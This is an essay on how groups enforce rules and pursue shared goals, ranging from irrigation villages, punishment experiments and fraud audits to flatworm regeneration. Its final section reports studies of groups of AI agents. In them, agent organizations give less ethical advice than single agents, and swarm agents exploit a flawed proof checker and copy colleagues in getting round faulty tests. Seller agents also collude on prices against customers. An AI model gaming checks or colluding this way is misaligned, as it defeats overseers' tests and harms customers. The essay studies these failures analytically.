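The fines can be small because a cheat is likely to be caught. In the village with the silted canal, a fine just above 6 is enough if the village catches everyone who stays at home. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 60, which is more than any farmer owns. Ostrom thought small fines also reassure people. Most farmers will obey if they believe others do, and an occasional fine shows them that somebody is checking.

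Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies relevant to the principles and found them well supported. They suggested splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the one around the resource. Some of the studies they reviewed criticized the list for omitting external pressures, such as sudden changes in market prices. The evidence is mostly case studies, which can show that lasting groups tend to have these features but not that a failing group would recover by adopting them, since trust among members may make it easier both to run a court and to share water.

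### Paying to punish

Experiments can test whether punishment itself makes the difference. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a game almost identical to the canal problem. They played in groups of four, and each started every round with 20 units of money. In half the rounds, players could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit a player spent on punishment took 3 units from the person punished.

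The canal example shows why a selfish player might not bother to punish. If three farmers contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each. If each of the three spends 1 on punishing him, he loses 9 and is left with 13, less than the 16 he would have had by contributing. The punishment costs the village 12 in all. If it persuades him to contribute from then on, the village gains 6 a year and recovers the cost in two years, but each of the three would rather leave the punishing to the other two.

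Fehr and Gächter put the students with new people in every round, so those who paid to punish had no hope of recovering the cost. They punished anyway, and mostly those who gave more than average punished those who gave less. In the last round with punishment, about three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, whereas in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or less. Students said that free-riders made them angry, and this anger may be how people overcome the second-order problem.

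In short games, punishment can use up most of the gains from extra contributions. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) let the same groups play for 50 rounds, and the groups that could punish ended up richer than those that couldn't, because after the early rounds the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep people contributing. In a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, people cooperated more in societies that punished uncooperative members more. Ratnieks and Wenseleers see a parallel with their insects, but point out that coercion in an insect colony usually keeps reproduction unequal, whereas in human groups it often makes shares fairer.

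Punishment doesn't always increase cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with students in 16 cities. Players in Boston and Melbourne almost never punished anyone who had given more than they had, but players in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat often did. The game hid who had punished whom, but some seemed to be taking revenge on people they suspected of having punished them earlier. With punishment available, average contributions were about 18 out of 20 in Boston and about 6 in Athens.

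This kind of punishment was more common where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and similar offences, and where the rule of law was weaker. The study covered only 16 groups of students, so it can't show that either factor causes such punishment, but it does show that the power to punish isn't enough. The judgment before a punishment has to rest on a rule that most members accept, and in Valencia a court makes that judgment in public.

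### A trader who checked his own trades

Firms usually hand policing to specialists. Auditors compare the accounts with the stock and the bank statements. Firms also separate duties, so that no one can both carry out a transaction and record it, and a thief needs an accomplice. If one employee in 20 would steal, and the firm picks two employees independently for these roles, the chance that both would steal is 1 in 400. The protection is much weaker if one of the two chooses the other or is her boss.

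Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because it had let one man, Nick Leeson, run both its futures trading in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. The Board of Banking Supervision's inquiry put the hidden losses at £208 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank failed two months later.

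In the summer of 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could override the controls and recommended taking the settlement work away from him, but his managers never did. He appeared to be making large profits, and bonuses at the bank depended on profits, so the people who could have restrained him had a reason to leave him alone.

Employees often know about a fraud before any auditor does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the stock market regulator 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their job for the worse. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared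 with 14% elsewhere. This suggests that many employees in other industries see fraud and sensibly keep quiet.

### When the police serve somebody else

Auditors have interests of their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, whatever the chimneys emitted. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors needed much the same skills under both systems, so the improvement came from changing whom they answered to.

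Honest policing can still enforce a bad rule. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) showed with a mathematical model that a group can keep almost any behaviour stable, including behaviour that harms everyone, by punishing both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers. The behaviour persists because nobody gains by being the first to stop complying or punishing.

Punishing members who appear to be slacking is dangerous for a group that depends on its members to report what only they know. A welder who halts production because he suspects a bad batch of steel looks the same in the day's figures as one who is slacking. If the bicycle firm punishes him, the next welder who notices a problem will keep working.

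The American aviation regulator gives up some of its power to punish pilots so that they will report their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send these reports to a system run by NASA, which neither licenses nor fines pilots. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Some careless pilots escape punishment, but the regulator learns of near misses that would otherwise have gone unreported.

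## Acting on a goal that belongs to the group

Fines, bonuses and audits change what a member stands to gain. But two people can want exactly the same thing, fully understand their situation, and still have trouble explaining why they should act to get it. Game theorists illustrate this with the Hi-Lo game, in which two players who can't talk each choose High or Low. Each player gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

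Nearly everyone chooses High. But a player who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only that they should match the other player's choice. Whether both choose High or both choose Low, neither gains by switching alone. High is the better bet if the other player has more than a 1 in 11 chance of choosing it, but the rules don't guarantee even that, because the other player faces the same question.

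A player can't justify choosing High by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option. That assumption makes High worth 5 on average and Low worth 0.5, but if this reasoning is sound, the other player will follow it too and choose High for certain, so the assumption of equal odds was false. Caring about the other's winnings as much as their own doesn't help the players either, because it only changes the payoffs to 20 and 2, and the game is still Hi-Lo.

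### Asking what "we" should do

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning (Gold, *Team Reasoning*). A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her own part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both players to choose High, so she chooses High.

Sugden and Bacharach disagree about what a team reasoner should do when the others may not reason as a team. Suppose a farmer in the village with the silted canal believes that the other three will stay at home. If he digs, the village as a whole gains 6, but he loses 6. Under Bacharach's theory, he should dig if he identifies with the village and wants the highest total. Sugden's theory doesn't require him to dig, because it requires people to reason as a team only when they have assurance that the others will too and that everyone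 will gain. Under his theory, all four farmers dig if they have that assurance.

Critics think simpler ideas can explain why people choose High. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) added a rule that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone, a property called payoff dominance. The rule gives the right answer but doesn't explain why a player should follow it, and Harsanyi later abandoned it. Thomas Schelling had shown that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out. Margaret Gilbert objected that the fact that an option stands out gives me no reason to choose it unless I expect you to choose it too. This is a good objection to focal points as a theory of rational choice, but people may pick what stands out without needing a reason.

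All these theories predict High in Hi-Lo, so distinguishing between them requires a different game. Suppose two players each choose one of four options and are paid only if they match. Three of the options pay 10, and the players can't tell these three apart. The fourth pays 9. A team reasoner sees that two people choosing among the 10s would match only a third of the time, for an average of 3.3, so she picks the 9. A player who expects the other to choose at random gets 2.5 on average from a 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so he picks a 10.

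Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments to test team reasoning against theories in which players respond to a partner who doesn't think ahead. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival theories. David Butler (2012) found choices broadly consistent with team reasoning, but Bacharach's formula didn't predict how common team reasoning would be. Briony Pulford and colleagues (2017) tested six theories on a game in which players take turns to cooperate or stop, and only team reasoning and one other theory fitted the results. People probably reason as a team sometimes, but nobody can yet predict very well when they will.

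### Shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains joint action without assuming a new kind of reasoning. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends that this happen because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans needn't match in every detail. One may care about the colour and the other about the price, as long as one doesn't paint the wall red and the other paint over it in blue.

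The requirement that plans fit together rules out some odd cases. Two gangsters might each intend that they go to New York together, each by locking the other in the boot of his car. They want the same result, but they aren't acting together.

Gold and Sugden argue that people could meet Bratman's conditions while each was only making the best response to the other. They offer team reasoning as an alternative account, and *What Is Team Reasoning?* lists this among the theory's uses. Bratman's account also fits a pair of painters better than a large firm. Most welders at the bicycle firm, for example, have no intention about its plan to sell in Portugal. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, has argued that a large organization can still carry out a shared plan if its members accept their own parts, even if they don't care about the goal.

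### How a firm keeps its goal

Many firms announce their goals in a mission statement, but doing so may not matter much. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2015) found no link between the values that large American companies advertised on their websites and the companies' performance. Companies did better when employees thought their managers were honest and ethical, though employees may also think this because the company is doing well.

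A routine can preserve a goal that the people following it don't have in mind. Suppose the bicycle firm began checking every weld after a frame snapped under a customer. The manager who ordered the checks has retired, and the present inspector mainly wants his wages, but his work still protects riders. But a routine can also outlive its usefulness. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly. The pairs developed routines that made them faster, and sometimes kept using those routines when a different sequence of moves would have been better.

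Routines and contracts do not cover events that nobody foresaw. In a 1990 essay, the economist David Kreps explained corporate culture as a way to deal with such events. In a firm, the manager usually decides what to do when one occurs. Employees will accept her authority only if they expect her to use it fairly, and she has a reason to be fair if her reputation is worth more than what she could gain by cheating them.

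Suppose a firm gains 10 each time it treats its workers fairly in an unforeseen situation. If it exploits them, it gains 15 once, but nobody trusts it again, so it gains nothing afterwards. If there is always a 90% chance of another such situation, fairness is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. Fairness is worth more than exploitation as long as that chance is above a third, so a firm that is about to close may well exploit its workers.

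Workers can't judge whether the firm has kept its word unless they know what counts as fair in a situation that nobody described beforehand. Kreps thought a firm's culture supplies a general principle for this, which works much like a focal point. If everyone at the bicycle firm knows that safety comes before delivery dates, a welder who finds a strange flaw in the steel can stop work without waiting for instructions and expect his manager to back him. The principle has to be simple enough for people to see whether the firm follows it. Too many exceptions would make that impossible, so the firm will sometimes apply the principle even when another decision would have been more profitable.

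Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer (2003) created small cultures in a laboratory. Pairs of students had to describe office pictures to each other quickly, and each pair developed its own shorthand. When the experimenters merged pairs into larger firms, performance dropped by more than the students had expected, and they tended to blame their new partners. The students all still wanted to finish quickly, so the trouble came from their different conventions rather than their goals.

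### Two-headed flatworms

An inspector could probably explain what a weld check is for, but cells can restore an animal's anatomy after an injury without being able to describe it. The biologist Michael Levin treats this anatomy as a set point, a target state that a system returns to after a disturbance. He also thinks experience can change the set point. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of deer, in which a wound to a branched antler can make an extra branch grow at the same place in later years, after the original antlers have fallen off.

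Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane. Many cells connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, channels that let charged particles pass directly between cells, so voltages form a pattern across the body.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the middle pieces in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, for two or three days, then let them regrow in plain water. Three weeks later they cut the worms again, without octanol.

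| Worms cut | Liquid | Grew two heads | Grew one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal worms (nearly 600) | Octanol, then water | 25% | 72% |
| Two-headed worms from the first round (100) | Water | 100% | 0% |
| One-headed worms from the first round (155) | Water | 23% | 77% |

Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, so it can't have caused the second round of changes directly. Most surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the one-headed worms grew a second head after the next cut, though they had looked as if the treatment hadn't worked. The researchers found no difference between these worms and untreated ones in their tissues, the activity of key patterning genes or the placement of their stem cells, but their pattern of voltages was altered. The researchers could also return two-headed worms to normal regrowth by changing their voltages with another drug.

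Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes one drug that shifts cells' voltages in one direction and produces two-headed worms, and another that shifts them in the opposite direction and produces headless worms. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that a brief dose of octanol made some worms of a different species regrow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, although their genes hadn't changed.

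The experiments do not fully settle how the worm stores the pattern. Durant and colleagues could measure voltages only in the outermost layers of cells, and octanol may do more than block gap junctions. Levin's own laboratory also did much of this work. Still, the two-headed worms are strong evidence that a temporary disturbance can permanently change what a body rebuilds.

### The cognitive light cone and cancer

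In 2019, Levin proposed comparing very different agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. An agent's "cognitive light cone" is the region of space and time that it can take into account and try to affect. A bacterium may respond to the sugar it has encountered in the last few minutes. A dog can care about its home and its next walk, but not about what happens in another town next year. Together, the cells of a newt's leg can pursue a larger goal than any of them could alone, that of forming a leg of the right size and shape.

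On this view, cells enlarge their shared light cone by exchanging signals, and a cell that loses contact returns to pursuing goals on its own scale. Watson and Levin describe cancer as this kind of disconnection. A cancer cell treats less as its "self" but is no more selfish than any other cell. This explanation differs from selection among mutant cells, but the two are compatible. The change in a cell might be its loss of contact, and selection might explain why its descendants spread.

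Some evidence supports this. In 1966, Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno found that cells in rat liver tumours lacked the electrical connections that normal liver cells have. In 1975, Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put cells from a mouse tumour into early embryos, and some of the tumour cells helped form normal tissues in healthy mice. Brook Chernet and Levin (2013) gave frog embryos cancer-causing genes and found fewer tumour-like growths when they also added channels that restored the cells' normal voltage.

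None of these results shows that lost contact is the general cause of cancer. Mintz and Illmensee used an unusual tumour whose cells resemble those of an early embryo. Chernet and Levin traced the effect of voltage partly to a chemical that entered the cells and changed how they used their genes. This doesn't require the cells to resume working towards a larger goal. And Qing Chen and colleagues (2016) found that cancer cells that had spread to the brain used gap junctions to connect to healthy brain cells, which helped the tumours grow and survive chemotherapy.

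### Whether goals add anything to feedback

A sceptic can describe the flatworms without mentioning goals. In 2008, several laboratories found that switching off one gene, β-catenin, made planarians grow heads in place of tails. Feedback between genes, voltages and chemical signals could have two stable states, one for each body plan. Octanol would then move the system from one state towards the other, much as a push can move a ball into the next valley, and the worm's cells may have no more of a goal than the ball does.

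In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a related objection to accounts that treat any return to a preferred state as a sign of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a stable state. But an engineer gives a thermostat its purpose, while a cell's activity maintains the cell itself. They would count something as an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

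Levin's defence is mainly practical. Someone can warm a room by turning up the thermostat without knowing how its wiring works. Similarly, researchers might be able to change a body's set point and let the cells work out the details. As Watson and Levin point out, this approach predicts that experimenters can change what a body rebuilds without changing its genes, and the flatworm experiments confirm this. But a biologist who thought only about feedback with two stable states could have made the same prediction.

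The idea of a set point also fits some worms better than others. It correctly predicts that two-headed worms will regrow two heads. But the treated worms with one head don't seem to have a single target, since about one in four grows a second head after the next cut. For these worms, a detailed model of the feedback would be more useful than a goal. As with the group agents in List and Pettit's theory, the case for talking about goals depends on what doing so helps an observer predict, and doesn't require the cells to want anything.

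### Learning by adjusting links

Watson and Levin also explain how a group could come to pursue a larger goal without anybody giving it one. They borrow from neural networks, which learn by changing the strength of the links between simple units. If member B benefits when A is active, B can gain by becoming more responsive to A. B does this only for its own immediate benefit, but it also makes the pair more likely to act together. When many members do this, the pattern of links can store what has worked for the group.

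Suppose three welders and three painters each work the early or the late shift. Everyone likes to overlap with the others, and twice as much with their own teammates. Let s be 1 for early and −1 for late, and let w be the strength of the link between two people, which is 2 for teammates and 1 for everyone else. A worker joins the early shift if the pull on them is positive and the late shift if it is negative:

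pull on worker i = Σ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ, summed over the other five workers

Now and then a holiday scrambles the shifts at random. Workers picked at random then reconsider one at a time until nobody wants to move. Seven times out of eight, all six end up on the same shift. Otherwise, the welders settle on one shift and the painters on the other, and they are stuck because a welder who switched would join three painters, worth 3, but leave two teammates, worth 4.

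Now let each link change slightly whenever the workers have settled:

change in wᵢⱼ = 0.1 × sᵢ × sⱼ

A link grows when two people share a shift and weakens when they don't. After 40 holidays, about 35 of them ending in agreement, the links between teammates have grown from 2 to 6 and those between welders and painters from 1 to 4. When the teams are on different shifts, a welder now feels a pull of 12 from her two teammates and 12 from the three painters. One more agreement makes the painters' pull stronger, and from then on all six always end up together. The group has learned to avoid its worse arrangement, although each link changed only in response to the two people it joined.

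This depends on the links changing slowly. If they changed by 2 each time, a split after the first holiday would flip the links between welders and painters from 1 to −1, and the teams would then split seven times out of eight. The workers also need time to settle between holidays and enough holidays to experience different arrangements. They must also reach the better arrangement more often to begin with, or they will learn the worse one.

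Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, found a similar effect in simulated weights joined by springs that slowly give way under stress. In a network of 15 weights, the springs deformed while the network rested in one arbitrary position. The network then returned to that position from more than 98% of random starts, which shows that it had formed a memory of a single position, though not necessarily a good one.

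When repeated shocks moved networks of 300 weights between many positions, the networks began to settle in positions with unusually little stress as their springs adapted. Stress was measured with the original springs. Some of these positions had less stress than any the unadapted network had found from the same starts. The typical result was 3.4 standard deviations better than the original average. If results on the study's logarithmic scale follow a normal curve, the original network would do this well from about one in 3,000 random starts. The adapted network is therefore much more reliable than a single attempt with the original springs, but a few thousand such attempts might do as well.

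The simulations show that this kind of adaptation doesn't need natural selection or a reward for the whole group, but they don't show that cells or employees learn this way. Watson and Levin say nobody yet knows which biological networks meet the conditions. They also concede that their models of ecological communities, which use a single layer of symmetric links, haven't produced a new individual. They suspect that this would take networks with several layers.

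## Groups made of AI agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that putting safe agents together doesn't guarantee a safe group, even if one organization controls all the agents and gives them compatible objectives. Suppose the bicycle firm replaces its office staff with ten copies of one language model, which the developer has trained to refuse unlawful requests and has tested alone. The firm can't assume that the ten agents will be at least as careful as one, even though each can catch what another misses.

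Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organizations built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. For most tasks, "ethics" meant how well the result fitted the constitution that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow.

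Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted a larger market share and higher profits. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and paid a large settlement. In the AI organizations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing. A language model then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics.

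The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to choose the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both programs by running them.

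On average, the organizations did better on business and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on the 7-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned perfect ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Plans to sell more painkillers, for example, scored 5.16 when a single agent wrote them and 3.42 when an organization did.

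A language model might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what each would do if carried out. The raters didn't know which kind of system had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than between the model's ratings of 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57).

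### How careful members made a less careful group

The records of the agents' work suggest two causes. The first is the division of work. A manager agent split each task into subtasks, and instructions it left out of the subtasks tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles voiced ethical concerns, but agents assigned only to project revenues or search the web didn't. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Of the 50 organizations, 37 relied on a language model alone.

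The second cause is that objectors lost their influence. In the consultancies, agents that were focused on their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software teams, reviewers could reject work but usually ran the existing tests and approved it. In one case, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself.

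Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of ten agents independently has a 30% chance of refusing a job.

| Rule | Chance that nobody does the job |
|---|---|
| One agent works alone | 30% |
| Any of the ten can block the job | 97% |
| The job stops if at least six refuse | 5% |
| The job goes ahead if any three are willing | 0.2% |

The same ten agents can be far more or far less cautious than one agent, depending on the aggregation rule. Shen and colleagues' consultancies came closest to the last row, because the willing agents carried on without the others.

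The researchers inferred this explanation from the records and didn't test either cause by switching it on and off. They sampled 90 organizations with 3 to 16 agents and different chains of command, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure. Simple attempts to add a review step didn't close the gap.

### Newer and different models

The gap depends on the model. The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. All scores here run from 0 to 1.

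| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Organizations' business lead, Opus 4.1 | Organizations' business lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News articles | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organizations and single agents nearly closed in two of the three settings, but the organizations' lead in business nearly disappeared too. The results therefore don't show that a firm can get the extra effectiveness without acting less ethically. In the third setting, the news task, the newer model made single agents and organizations more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change.

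Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models mostly didn't. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5 mini was worse at business in a group, partly because it failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules, single agents did better in only some scenarios. The larger difference was 1.4 points on the bank task (p = 0.03), but with ten scenarios, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

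All five models date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic cases. But even one case means a developer can't test a model alone and assume the result holds for a team. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says current evaluations mostly fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

### Structure in place of good members

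Firms use auditors so that they don't have to rely on every employee being honest. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that designers should treat AI agents the same way and get reliable results from the structure around them. He built a system of three agents for writing short documents. The Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, and the system accepts drafts that score at least 85.

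The Critic can't read the sources because it has no function for opening them, whereas a human reviewer who was told not to read them could do so anyway. The Composer can't ignore the Corroborator the way Barings' managers ignored their auditors, because a draft that the Corroborator rejects goes no further.

Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. In 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

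In one case, the Composer had to review a body of research using only the titles and snippets from a list of search results. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. In its second, it only pointed out the problem. Its third draft listed the papers, which was honest but not what the task required, and scored 28. In its fourth, the Composer openly refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which earned it an 85 from the Critic.

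The evidence for the general claim is much weaker than the case suggests. Waites didn't compare his system with a single agent or with a different structure. No outside experts checked the Corroborator's verdicts. He treats the even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would also split about evenly. The rising scores come from a Critic of the same model family as the Composer. Scores that depended partly on luck would also rise, because a project ends when it gets a high one. People supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction. He acknowledges most of these limits and calls for controlled experiments.

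Waites's results and those of Shen and colleagues seem to conflict, since both systems gave agents a partial view of the task. The results may differ because of who was responsible for the constraint. In Waites's system, one agent has the job of checking for unsupported claims, can see everything it needs to do so, and can stop the work. The consultancies let agents raise concerns but not stop the work. Reviewers in the software teams could reject work but had no clear duty to look for harm.

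An experiment could test this by adding a reviewer to the consultancies and varying whether it sees the whole proposal, whether it has a written standard, and whether it can block the proposal. If a reviewer with all three closed the ethics gap without eliminating the business lead, Waites's argument would hold for ethics as well as for facts. I expect ethics to be harder, because checking a sentence against its source is a narrower task than predicting whom a lending plan will hurt, and a reviewer that is a copy of the writer may miss the same problems the writer did.

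### Cheats and objectors among a hundred agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind described an experiment in which nobody assigned a reviewer, in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems, a message board, a shared library and private messages, as The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* explains. The agents also had a channel for complaints. They all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers had told them not to cheat and warned that cheaters would be caught.

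Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes 100 of Google's AI agents working on 71 math problems. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and others learned of it through their shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents submitted false solutions to the remaining problems. Nine agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and 5 held back at first but gave in after seeing others get ahead. Another 24 refused to use it, and 62 never noticed it.

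Some of the agents that refused to cheat tried to enforce the rule. They checked other agents' proofs, warned their peers, filed formal complaints, proposed a repair to the checker and declared a boycott, refusing to submit more solutions until somebody dealt with the cheating. None of this worked. Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos* reports that nobody was watching the complaint channel continuously, and that the objectors had no power to remove false results or penalize anyone.

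The agents that refused to cheat outnumbered those that cheated by 24 to 14. Like the farmers of Valencia, they could see the offence and had a rule to appeal to, but unlike them, they had no court. The DeepMind researchers propose institutions that would provide one, with penalties that start small and rules that the agents help to make. Both features are on Ostrom's list. The researchers also advise against cutting off communication, because agents without an official channel may set up a hidden one, and because the channels that spread the cheating method also carried the warnings. The proposals are reasonable, but the study didn't test them, and it describes only one group of agents.

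It also can't show how much the cheats' example influenced the others. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied that question in 17 experiments on six models, according to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026). Agents had to write code to pass a faulty test. They were told not to get round the test, but could report the fault. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague had done so and that the grader had accepted the result. Only 4% did when all the work in the shared records was honest.

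In another of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still submitted one. Honeybee policing reduces egg-laying only through natural selection. Similarly, a reviewer that blocks bad work may leave agents just as ready to produce it, unless a developer uses the rejections in training.

In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds after Vaid planted one violation, though warnings from honest agents slowed the rise. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a colleague's accepted shortcut. The work is a preprint, and Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments.

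### Agents that think alike

Groups of agents also fail when no agent breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments, nearly all with groups of identical Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no means of coordinating. They all sent requests constantly to try to get in first, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. People in a queue might also behave badly, but they would probably not all choose the same bad strategy.

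Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting changes to the shared code and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still had few conflicts. All the games were bad. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning fixed roles made little difference.

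The agents did better when the work divided easily. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. But the swarm used about four times as much computing and could search more widely. In the code that both groups searched, they found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computing.

Anthropic also repeated the hidden-profile test, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, although one agent given all the facts was right almost every time. With only two options, chance would give 50%, so the groups of other models did worse than chance, much like the students in 1985.

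#### Cooperating against the customer

The agents coordinated very well in one of Anthropic's experiments. Three to eight agents ran competing shops that sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. Economists expect such sellers to undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Suppose three shops buy at 10 and sell to 90 customers, who all go to the cheapest shop. If all three charge 16, each sells to 30 customers and earns 180. A shop that drops its price to 15 gets all 90 customers and earns 450, so the others cut their prices too.

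The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The sellers had solved the same problem of interests as the farmers with the canal, but at the expense of people outside the group. A firm that buys from these sellers would want them to work together less effectively.

### Training agents together

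A developer can also train agents as a group so that they learn to cooperate. OpenAI described two such projects in 2019, both of them about games. In OpenAI Five, five copies of one network learned to play Dota 2, in which teams of five heroes fight. The researchers set each hero's reward with a number, τ, that they called "team spirit":

reward of a hero = (1 − τ) × its own score + τ × the team's average score

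If one hero scores 10 and the others score nothing, that hero receives a reward of 10 when τ is 0, and each of the five receives 2 when τ is 1. The researchers started with a low τ and raised it during training, because a hero's own score gives it clearer feedback while it learns basic skills, just as a difference reward is easier to learn from than a shared one. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

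The other project was a game of hide-and-seek. At each moment, every hider gained a point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The hiders therefore succeeded or failed as a team. The hiders learned to build shelters together. Agents on both sides also learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics, which the researchers hadn't intended.

OpenAI's Noam Brown, who was working on this kind of training for language models, said in a 2025 interview that today's AI systems resemble cavemen. Humans achieved much more once they had a civilization, and he hoped that large numbers of AI agents might do the same by cooperating and competing over a long time, though he was not reporting a result.

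Training on a group's reward may act like selection among groups. Training keeps changes to a network that raise its reward, much as natural selection keeps genes that leave more copies. If the reward goes to the team and all the members run the same network, training can't favour one member's network over another's. In the Price equation's terms, there is no variation within the group, as in a body that grew from one cell.

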